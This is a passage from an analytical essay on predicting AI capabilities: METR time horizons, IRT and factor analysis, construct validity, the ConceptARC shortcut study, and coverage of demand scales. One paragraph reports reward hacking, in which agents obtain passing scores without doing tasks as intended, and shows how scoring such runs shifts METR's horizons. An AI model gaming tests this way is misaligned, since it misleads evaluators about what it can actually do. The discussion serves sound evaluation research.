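where λ, the loading, measures how strongly a benchmark's scores depend on the factor. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 actually correlate at 0.9, they have something in common that the single factor misses, and the researcher adds another factor. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

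### Difficulty before anyone has tried the task

Knowing a system's ability is of little use without knowing the difficulty of the new task. If an evaluator knows that the system's ability θ is exactly 1 and the task's discrimination a is 1, but its difficulty b could be anything from −1 to 3, the chance of success could be anything from 88% down to 12%. IRT estimates b from attempts at the item, so it can't estimate b for a task nobody has attempted.

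An evaluator can predict how a model will do on a new item from the tested pool by assuming that the item's difficulty follows the pool's distribution, and averaging over that distribution. This doesn't work for a law firm that wants to predict performance on contracts if the pool contains none. Factor analysis has the same limitation, because a new benchmark's loadings can't be estimated until models have taken it.

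The evaluator therefore needs a measure of difficulty that is available in advance, such as ADeLe's demand ratings. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, recommends sorting tests into difficulty levels beforehand and plotting the system's success rate against level. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. A low threshold makes sense for security because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in ten attempts.

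METR measures difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. This is often the easiest measure for a user to get, because many businesses already estimate working time for scheduling or billing.

### METR's time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

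An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

p(t) = σ(β · ln(h/t))

This is the item response model with ln(h) as the ability and ln(t) as the difficulty, except that each agent, rather than each item, has its own slope β. METR fits each agent's curve separately, so an agent's horizon, unlike an ECI score, doesn't depend on which other agents were tested.

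The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so reviewing 200 contracts that take half an hour each counts as a half-hour task done 200 times, not a 100-hour task.

### Predicting success on a 40-hour task

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers determine its whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β · ln(289/27) must equal ln(4), which makes β about 0.585. A 40-hour task lasts 2,400 minutes, and the curve gives

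p(2,400) = σ(0.585 · ln(289/2,400)) = σ(−1.24) ≈ 0.22

The model should therefore succeed on about 22% of 40-hour tasks, if the curve still holds at that length. But 40 hours is far longer than most of the original tasks, so this estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. The same curve gives a success rate of 10% for tasks of about 206 hours and 99% for tasks of about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

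There is evidence that difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's model was also better at predicting results left out of the fit (cross-validation).

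A single curve fitted across that flat stretch will probably be too shallow for longer tasks, in which case the true success rate on 40-hour tasks is below 22%. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the flat stretch, so a small change in success rate would change it a lot.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, that would put the estimated success rate on a 40-hour task between 15% and 32%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28–47%. The rate of progress is more robust, since the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR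 gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Users also have to decide whose time to count as a task's length. METR's professionals lacked an employee's background, so its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire would take. Suppose a task takes a firm's own specialist two hours and a newcomer ten. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task and 39% on a ten-hour one. The lower figure is the appropriate one, so a manager who used the specialist's time would expect too much of the model.

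In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is very small and biased towards METR's peers. He also considers the tasks unrealistic. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes.

Even within METR's own tasks, length leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate for that length is roughly right for a large batch of similar tasks, but it is a poor guide to the result on any one of them.

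### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the agent's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of METR's hardest tasks, which left its upper limit unclear. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If its curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its chance of success on a 40-hour task would be between 23% and 57%.

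Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the noise arises because METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and because it more often has to guess how long the very long ones take a person. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

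Cheating is a further source of uncertainty. METR's reviewers look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three values of the horizon, depending on how it scored such runs. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 8 of 20 runs on tasks of a given length and cheats in 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. That length is above the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule and below it under the other two.

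METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, adding tasks estimated to take people much longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks address the shortage of long tasks, but errors in the estimated times will still affect the time horizons.

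The update also shows a limit of using human time to measure difficulty. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so by time alone it would count as easier than the software tasks those models complete.

### How many dimensions are needed

One number can summarise a model's existing scores surprisingly well. The ECI, an index computed from many benchmarks, predicts a good deal about how models do on METR's software tasks. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

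Researchers disagree about how many ability scores there should be. The ADeLe team, which includes Microsoft researchers, cites three conflicting analyses of language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), Ilić found a single general factor the same year, and Burnham of Epoch AI found two components in 2025.

The ADeLe team blames changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If they all read English well, reading won't appear as a factor, and neither will an ability they all lack, though a new task may depend on either. Human abilities have a stable structure, and psychologists spent decades broadening their tests. But developers release new AI systems every few months, and the benchmarks for them cover much less ground.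 Burnham's benchmarks were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. The team makes a similar complaint about the ECI, whose scale can shift whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks.

It also argues, less convincingly, that language models can't have only one to three underlying abilities and also be "jagged", or strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem easier. If law exams are easy and counting letters is hard for every model, a single ability can describe them all, because the difficulties b account for the jaggedness. More than one ability is needed only when different models are strong at different tasks.

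A single factor can also explain most of the variation in benchmark scores but little of the variation on individual tasks. Suppose general ability accounts for 20% of the variation between models on each item, and the other 80% is specific to that item. Averaging 100 such items largely cancels out the item-specific variation, so general ability accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/100), or 96%, of the variation in the average. Two such benchmarks would correlate at 0.96, but two single items would correlate at only 0.2. A good fit to benchmark averages is therefore weak evidence that an index can predict success on one new task.

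Data from real work suggest that ability scores lose much information. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring a model's training than at writing code to run finished models. On the logistic scale, that gap is as large as the effect of making a task about 39 times longer, judging by the drop in success in October between tasks of two to four hours and tasks of four to eight hours. Differences in task length may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

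Naam compares predictions with real work. He estimates that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, while the horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He notes that METR's task lengths may be up to ten times as long as a specialist would need, which would explain only part of the gap.

The ADeLe team considers METR's measure close to its own Volume scale and argues that adding other dimensions substantially improves predictions. In its published results, however, the full set of measures predicted performance on new benchmarks only slightly better than a single rating of general difficulty did. Those benchmarks consist mostly of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra scales would improve on predictions from human time alone for a week-long software project. The team also concedes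 that the initial choice of dimensions matters little, as long as evaluators then test which of them predict a given model's results.

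## Validity: whether the abstraction captures what decides success

A scale can predict a model's results well and still measure something other than its name suggests. Suppose a scale labelled "reasoning" tracks how long a task is. Its predictions will be good as long as tasks that need more reasoning are also longer, but they will be wrong for a user whose task is long and simple. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of a test result. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s because they can't observe personality traits or abilities directly.

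Validity depends on what a test score is taken to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but asks for a clearer argument when the same score is used to measure logical reasoning. *From Measurement to Meaning* (Koyejo, 2025) recommends starting with the claim someone wants to make and then working out what evidence would support it.

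Construct validity is how well a result reflects what it is supposed to measure (the construct), such as reasoning. Predictive validity is how well a result predicts later results. External validity is how far a finding holds for tasks, systems and settings outside the study.

A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2026), analyses the scores of many language models on 19 kinds of task. The number of parameters in a model accounts for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, so size helps predict scores even though it is not an ability.

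The three kinds of abstraction need different evidence:

| | Capability model | Demand scale | Latent ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Each predicate is true exactly when the thing it names is true | Ratings rise when the named demand rises, and not otherwise | Tests of the ability correlate with each other more than with tests of other abilities |
| Predictive validity | The agent succeeds at new plans that the model says will work | Predicted success rates match results on tasks nobody had run | Scores predict results on benchmarks left out of the analysis |
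| External validity | The model still holds outside the simulator | Predictions hold for real work and for the user's harness | The same abilities explain the scores of newer systems |

Construct validity for a latent ability has two parts. For mathematical ability, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and each should correlate less with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

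To help locate faults in a demand scale, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the loose background concept, its precise definition, the measuring instrument and the individual measurements. In ADeLe, these would be the ordinary meaning of reasoning, the rubric's definition of it, GPT-4o applying the rubric, and a rating of 3 for one question. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between these levels. For example, a hospital might define caution as checking before any irreversible action, but tell its raters to count how often the robot asks for confirmation.

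Benchmark makers often provide little evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. One of the group's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

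### The ConceptARC study

*Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that solve ARC-style puzzles use the abstractions the puzzles' designers intended. The study used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids.

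The main models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models. Each model received the grids either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. It had one attempt at each test grid and had to return the completed grid and a rule in words. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning and whether the model could run Python code. They compared the results with data from an earlier study in which people recruited online solved the puzzles as images.

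The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules express the designers' abstraction, unintended rules fit the puzzle's examples but miss the abstraction, and incorrect rules don't fit the examples. When four team members independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

These are the results with medium reasoning effort and Python:

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
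|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7% |

The last column uses text puzzles for the models and images for people. The fourth reasoning model, o4-mini, got 77.7% of the text grids right, but the team didn't classify its rules. Three models that don't reason at length, including GPT-4o, scored below 15% on text and almost zero on images.

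The human figure of 7% may be too low, because the team couldn't classify the rules for 19% of people's correct answers, where the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rest, it would be about 9%. People also never saw the number grids, which might have led them to take the same shortcuts.

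Accuracy on text also partly measured whether models followed formatting instructions. Without Python, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% under the official rules, but 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong layout, for example with brackets around the rows.

On images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image grids but completed only 29.2% correctly. Models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software.

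Beger and colleagues describe these results as gaps between performance and competence, a distinction that goes back to Chomsky. An evaluator who used accuracy to measure abstract reasoning would overrate these models on text and underrate them on images. The study didn't cover newer models, which score much higher on ARC puzzles and may use the intended rules more often.

### Why the rule matters for new tasks

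In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour with the lowest density, the one filling the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because shapes lower in the stack are partly covered. It worked for all the puzzle's examples and would also have worked for its other test grids, so testing on those grids would not have exposed the shortcut. The shortcut would fail on a stack with a thin ring on top, because the ring also has a low density.

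An evaluator who records only that Claude can find the bottom shape puts both kinds of stack in one cell. Success then depends on a feature the vocabulary leaves out, which breaks the assumption that the described features decide success. On puzzles given as text, o3 produced a correct grid using the intended rule 55% of the time and using some other rule about 21% of the time. If none of those other rules worked on a new set of puzzles and nothing else changed, its accuracy would drop from 76% to 55%.

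An unintended rule won't necessarily fail, though. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for cells next to a region of background that reaches the edge of the grid. Programmers use a similar test to find what lies outside an outline, and it works for any closed shape. But Gemini's version recolours only the cells that touch the outer background, so it would leave the middle of a thick shape unchanged. Beger and colleagues accept that non-human strategies can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. For prediction, it matters whether the rule keeps working, and whether the puzzle's designers intended it is only indirect evidence of that.

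One objection to the method is that a model may find the answer in one way and then state a different rule. The researchers checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model had produced, and it did in more than 90% of cases. But the model could have produced the grid first and then written a rule to fit it. When the answer is correct, the check also can't show whether the model used the intended rule or a successful shortcut, because both lead to the same grid.

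The stated rules also varied between runs. The team ran three models three times each on 48 test grids. The overall share of each type of rule barely changed, but only 54–56% of the grids got the same type every time. The 27% for o3 therefore measures how often it states such rules overall, and doesn't identify a fixed set of puzzles on which it takes shortcuts.

### Dimensions taken from human psychology

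Zhou and colleagues based ADeLe's ability scales on a taxonomy that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They start from the idea that everyday words such as "smart" developed because they help people explain and predict behaviour. They kept dimensions they considered meaningful for machines as well as people, such as reasoning and comprehension. They dropped auditory processing because it doesn't apply to language models, and they regard working memory and processing speed as not very informative about AI systems. They also added the knowledge and extraneous scales.

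These are good reasons for choosing scales that people can understand, but they don't show that the same scales describe how a machine succeeds. In ConceptARC, a system could choose a colour because the number encoding it was the largest on the grid. A description of the puzzle's spatial reasoning would not reveal this shortcut.

The same study provides evidence that different things are hard for people and for models. People solved 89% of the puzzles about cleaning up a noisy grid and 61% of those about counting. Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 47% of the clean-up puzzles and 80% of the counting puzzles. Across all 16 concepts, the researchers found no significant correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. This is probably partly because the answer to a counting puzzle is often only a short row of cells, whereas a clean-up puzzle requires the model to reproduce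 a whole grid. ADeLe's volume scale might capture some of this, which supports the decision to go beyond human abilities.

Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns reviews, used factor analysis to try to sort the scores of 591 language models into abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They couldn't find an acceptable fit with those abilities, but they did with two factors, a general one that affected every test and another that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The human categories may have failed because they don't suit machines, or because there were too few benchmarks to separate them.

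Meertens and colleagues compare assessing AI systems to assessing crows and octopuses, which live in such different conditions that a fair test of one may not suit the other. They think comparison is still possible, since two systems may respond to similar kinds of information through different mechanisms. But systems with the same ability profile may fail on different tasks if their mechanisms differ. Meertens and colleagues also point out that tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do. Similarly, a profile of human-like abilities may miss what decides whether a group of AI agents succeeds, because individual abilities don't describe how the agents share work.

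Human-derived dimensions can still be useful if they predict well. ADeLe's scales predict results on new benchmarks better than chance and somewhat better than a single rating of difficulty. This supports using them as predictors for the kinds of task tested, but doesn't show that a model with a high "reasoning" score reasons as a person does.

### Annotators that share a system's blind spots

A language model that rates the demands of tasks may miss the same difficulties that cause other language models to fail. Suppose someone changes one word in a familiar riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. The model rating the task may overlook the change and give every demand a low rating. The system under test may overlook it too and give the usual answer. The evaluator will then have predicted success, and won't be able to explain the failure from the ratings.

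These failures will at least show up as poor predictions if the battery contains many such riddles, but if it contains few, the scale will look accurate until users pose more of them.

Agreement between annotators only partly guards against errors. Two annotators that each misjudge 10% of tasks independently will both be wrong on about 1%, but if they learned the same mistakes from similar training data, they may both be wrong on the same 10% and agree perfectly. The ADeLe team's second annotator, DeepSeek-V3, can therefore reveal errors that only GPT-4o makes, but not errors that both models share. The human ratings are a better check on shared errors, though they cover only 900 of nearly 290,000 ratings, and human raters may miss things that are hard only for machines. How often annotators and tested systems share such errors is an open question.

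Other researchers have started to treat the annotator as an instrument that needs validation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a system in which one model scores others on nine cognitive dimensions, and argues that a well-founded theory doesn't guarantee a working instrument. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how validity problems compound across the stages of an automated evaluation. Beger and colleagues tried using language models to judge the ConceptARC rules, but found the results weren't good enough and judged the rules by hand.

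### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose a model is tested only on short, simple tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and on long tasks that require hard reasoning, where it succeeds 30% of the time. A scale based on reasoning difficulty fits these results perfectly, and so does one based on length. For a long but simple task, the reasoning scale predicts 90% success and the length scale predicts 30%. More tests of the same two kinds can't show which prediction is right.

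Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out tasks whose other demands exceed the level being tested, but a task used to test reasoning at level 4 may still have other demands as high as 4. A curve that falls as reasoning demand rises may therefore fall partly because knowledge or volume demands are rising too. The preprint describes the method as allowing "causal" explanation, including explanation of what would happen if one demand were lower. A fitted curve can't support that claim, because it is drawn from tasks that differ in many ways at once.

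Latent ability scores have a similar problem, because the number of abilities that appear important can depend on the curve assumed to relate ability to score. Kearns fitted four statistical models to the same set of benchmark scores, and all four met the usual standards for a good fit. In the simplest, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and was moderately related to the AI models' size. When Kearns assumed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the largest factor explained only 41% and the second 37%.

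Kearns's preferred model uses the S-shaped curve and also treats size as an influence on ability. Kearns credits this model with removing the dominant factor, but the curve alone had already removed it, and the preferred model's three largest factors still correlate with size. On tasks left out of the analysis, the preferred model made smaller errors than an existing method on 12 of 19, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant.

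### Registered predictions and interventions

A stricter test of predictive validity is to publish predictions before anyone runs the system on a new benchmark. Holding back old results, as Kearns and the ADeLe team did, is weaker, because researchers who already have the results can try several formulas and report the one that works best. A registered test would have four steps:

1. The researchers fix the scales, the annotator, and the version and harness of the system.
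2. They rate the new tasks and publish a predicted chance of success for each, along with predictions from a simple rival such as one rating of general difficulty.
3. They state how they will compare the predictions and what result would count as a failure.
4. Someone runs the system.

If the predicted average is 80% on 1,000 independent tasks and the probabilities are right, the actual score should fall between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of such tests. A score of 70% would be clear evidence against the method. Researchers can test a capability model the same way, by publishing which plans they expect the agent to complete.

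A prediction registered in advance can still be right for the wrong reason if the new benchmark has the same coincidental correlations as the old ones. The most informative tasks are those for which rival explanations lead to different predictions, such as long but simple tasks.

To find out whether a demand causes failure, an evaluator has to change that demand and hold the others fixed. Beger and colleagues did something close to this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2. They replaced each number in the ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as "@" for every 3. The numbers only stand for colours, so the rules stayed the same. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second.

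The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual numbers and may also have used shortcuts based on them. Unlike the analysis of stated rules, this test doesn't depend on the model's description of its reasoning. But symbols may also be harder for a language model to process than digits. An evaluator could check this by swapping the digits with one another, which would break shortcuts based on their values while keeping the input equally easy to read.

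The AIME example suggests another test, in which an evaluator replaces the convenient numbers in a problem with awkward ones but keeps the solution steps the same. If the model's success rate fell, arithmetic would be responsible. If giving the model a calculator then restored its success rate, the case for that explanation would be stronger.

Capability models have an advantage here because the interrogation algorithm already works by intervention. Changing only the robot's battery charge gave direct evidence that travelling depends on the battery, at least in the simulator. A latent ability is harder to change on its own, but a developer could train a model further in mathematics and check whether scores rise mainly on the benchmarks that supposedly depend on mathematical ability.

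It is difficult to change only one demand of an ordinary language task. Adding steps to a problem usually makes the text longer, and rewording it may make it less familiar. Evaluators therefore need people, not just a language model, to rate both versions and check that the other demands have stayed the same.

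## Coverage: which tasks an abstraction and its tests reach

Even a valid abstraction supports predictions only about tasks that its vocabulary can describe and its tests have sampled. A task can fall outside this coverage for three reasons.

The vocabulary may not be able to express what the task requires. For example, a receptionist who has to ring a patient back at four o'clock while dealing with other calls must remember to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory. ADeLe has no scale for this, so ringing back at four could get the same ratings as ringing back now. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their rubrics apply only to text and don't fully cover navigation. Symbolic models have the same problem when the user's vocabulary lacks a predicate the task needs.

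A task may also fall in a cell that the vocabulary can express but nobody has tested. Moving a hospital to a new building might require planning at level 5. If the battery's hardest planning items are at level 3, the evaluator can describe the move correctly but has no results for planning at that level.

Finally, the tests may lack a condition that occurs in use. An agent might book every appointment correctly in tests where the timetable never changes. In a real clinic, someone may move a session to another site after the agent has read the timetable. The agent may then send the patient to the wrong place, even though the request and its demands are the same as in the tests.

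A missing feature requires a better vocabulary, an empty cell requires more tests, and a missing condition requires tests run under that condition. Reweighting old results can't close any of these gaps, because it works only when what the tests sampled overlaps with what users bring.

### Counting the combinations

ADeLe's 18 six-level scales allow 6^18 (about 1.0 × 10^14) demand profiles. Its 16,108 instances cover at most one in every 6.3 billion of them. Testing one instance of every profile, at one per second, would take about 3.2 million years.

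An evaluator who assumes that at most two demands interact at a time needs far fewer tests. Each of the 153 pairs of scales has 36 pairs of levels, so the tests must cover 5,508 pairings. Each instance covers 153 of them, one for each pair of scales, so at least 36 instances are needed. In principle, a few dozen well-chosen instances could cover them all.

Covering a pairing once doesn't measure how often the system succeeds on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the success rate on one pairing to within five percentage points takes 738 instances. For any two scales, each instance belongs to only one of the 36 pairings, so the battery would need at least 26,568 instances, more than ADeLe has.

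The instances would also have to be spread evenly, and those from existing benchmarks are not. In ADeLe, instances that are demanding on one scale tend to be demanding on others, and the abstraction scale correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Most of its benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds, and the estimates of the ability to model other minds used only about 300 instances. Zhou and colleagues believe that the missing combinations of demands are uncommon rather than impossible, so test writers could create them deliberately.

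### How ordered levels reduce the number of tests

If raising a demand never makes a task easier, a result at one level of a scale can predict results at other levels. A system that always succeeds at level 4 will then also succeed at lower levels, and one that always fails at level 2 will also fail at higher levels. If results don't vary between attempts, three tests are enough to find where success ends on a six-level scale. If the limit on each of the 18 scales didn't depend on the others, 54 tests would find them all.

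This shortcut can fail when demands interact. Suppose a system succeeds on a task with a knowledge demand of 4 and a reasoning demand of 1, and on another with these levels reversed. If the scales have separate limits, it will also succeed when both demands are 4. But it may fail if it has to reason about many specialised facts at once. Knowing only that higher levels are harder, we can't predict the result for any of the nine combinations in which both demands are 2, 3 or 4.

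Suppose tasks are rated on two scales with six levels each. If a system has a separate limit on each scale, 37 patterns of success and failure are possible. If the evaluator assumes only that higher demands never help, 924 patterns are possible. Without either assumption, there are 2^36, or about 69 billion. Assuming that higher demands never help therefore rules out most patterns even when demands interact, but the number that remain grows very quickly as scales are added.

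The order can also fail. For example, a longer question requires more reading, but the extra text may contain a hint. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models may solve very hard university mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. Success at a high level therefore makes success at a lower one more likely but does not guarantee it.

### A study of workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used demand ratings to match AI systems to kinds of work. They defined 18 capabilities of their own, including several kinds of memory, planning, and understanding of objects and other people. Their rubrics rate each capability from 0 to 5.

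The researchers assembled a battery of 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every item's demands on 18 capabilities. The researchers aimed for a mix of common and rare demand levels and took no more than about a tenth of the items from any one benchmark. The two models' ratings hardly correlated for prospective memory or for attention and inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions because many of the demands occurred together.

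| Dimension | Items that require it | Of these, at levels 1–2 | At level 3 | At level 4 | Average ability of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 83% | 9% | 7% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 92% | 6% | 2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 84% | 15% | 1% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 94% | 4% | 2% | 3.23 |
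| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 93% | 7% | 0% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 87% | 6% | 7% | 0.29 |

No item reaches level 5 on any dimension. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, but their averaging probably contributes. They averaged the two sets of ratings and then the capability levels within each dimension, so an item that required level 5 of one capability and level 3 of another would average to level 4.

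The ability estimates are on the same scale as the demands. The average estimate for semantic memory, 5.59, is higher than the demand of every item in the battery, and the average for language is higher than the demand of nearly every item. These figures depend on the assumed relation between ability and success. The battery contains almost no direct evidence of how the models handle demanding language tasks.

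The researchers recognised that language abilities might be hard to estimate from such a narrow range. They invented 20 artificial agents with known abilities, simulated their answers to the battery, and checked how well their method recovered those abilities. The result depended on how they combined an item's demands. If m_k is the agent's ability minus the item's demand on dimension k, and K is the number of dimensions the item requires, their rule is

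z = α − (1/τ) · ln[(1/K) · Σ exp(−τ · m_k)]

and the chance of success is σ(z). The constant α sets the overall level. When τ is close to zero, the rule averages the differences, so strengths make up for weaknesses. When τ is large, the weakest ability decides the result. For differences of 3 and −1 with α = 0, the chance of success is 73% under averaging, 27% under the weakest-link rule, and 42% with τ = 1.

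Across the artificial agents, the correlation between true and recovered language ability was 0.67 with averaging and 0.90 with τ = 1. The average correlation over all eight dimensions with τ = 1 was 0.84. The researchers chose τ = 1 because it gave the best result for the worst-recovered dimension, rather than on evidence from real models. They acknowledge that the same rule generated the answers and analysed them. The test therefore shows that the method works if the rule is right, but not whether a real model that handles level 2 language will behave as predicted at level 4.

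The method also had trouble estimating an agent's overall level from that agent's results alone. With a separate α for each agent, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12. Sharing one α across all agents raised it to 0.98.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed workers and kept 410 responses, covering six areas from warehousing to programming. Each worker picked the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, designed a "robot helper" by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. The researchers then calculated a suitability score for each system by averaging its abilities, weighted by these points.

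Workers in different jobs gave similar answers. For nearly every activity, they assigned the most points to planning, knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things). Hospitality and sales staff gave more weight to understanding other people's thoughts and emotions, and warehouse staff to spatial reasoning. Of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as the most suitable for all 18 activities, mainly because it was better at planning and integrating information. After weighting the scores by each activity's importance, the researchers identified research, administration and data analysis as the best candidates for AI use.

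These conclusions can help a company decide what to pilot, but they don't show that any model can do any of the jobs. The workers rated how important a capability is, not how much of it a task demands. Planning a small clinic's rota and planning an airline's timetable might get the same weights, so a system would get the same suitability score for both. Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative, not as probabilities of success. The ranking is also nearly constant partly because the weights are similar, so a system that is better at the common core of capabilities will lead almost everywhere.

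This study has all three kinds of gap. Workers gave about 7 of every 100 points to the two capabilities that the researchers dropped, which roughly measures what the vocabulary misses. Tasks at level 5 can be described but have no tests. The researchers also tested models on their own, mostly with text, whereas companies increasingly use agents with tools and external memory. A tool that keeps track of objects, for example, could make up for a model's poor object permanence.

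### Tests generated from a grammar

A program can fill some empty cells automatically by using a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building expressions. For instance, a formula may be a statement, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "or". By applying such rules repeatedly, the program can produce new formulas of any length.

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, used this method for AutoEval, a benchmark presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It tests whether a language model preserves the meaning of a formula when translating it into English and back:

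1. A grammar generates a formula, such as "p1 and p2 and p1", where p1 means that it is raining today and p2 that it was sunny yesterday.
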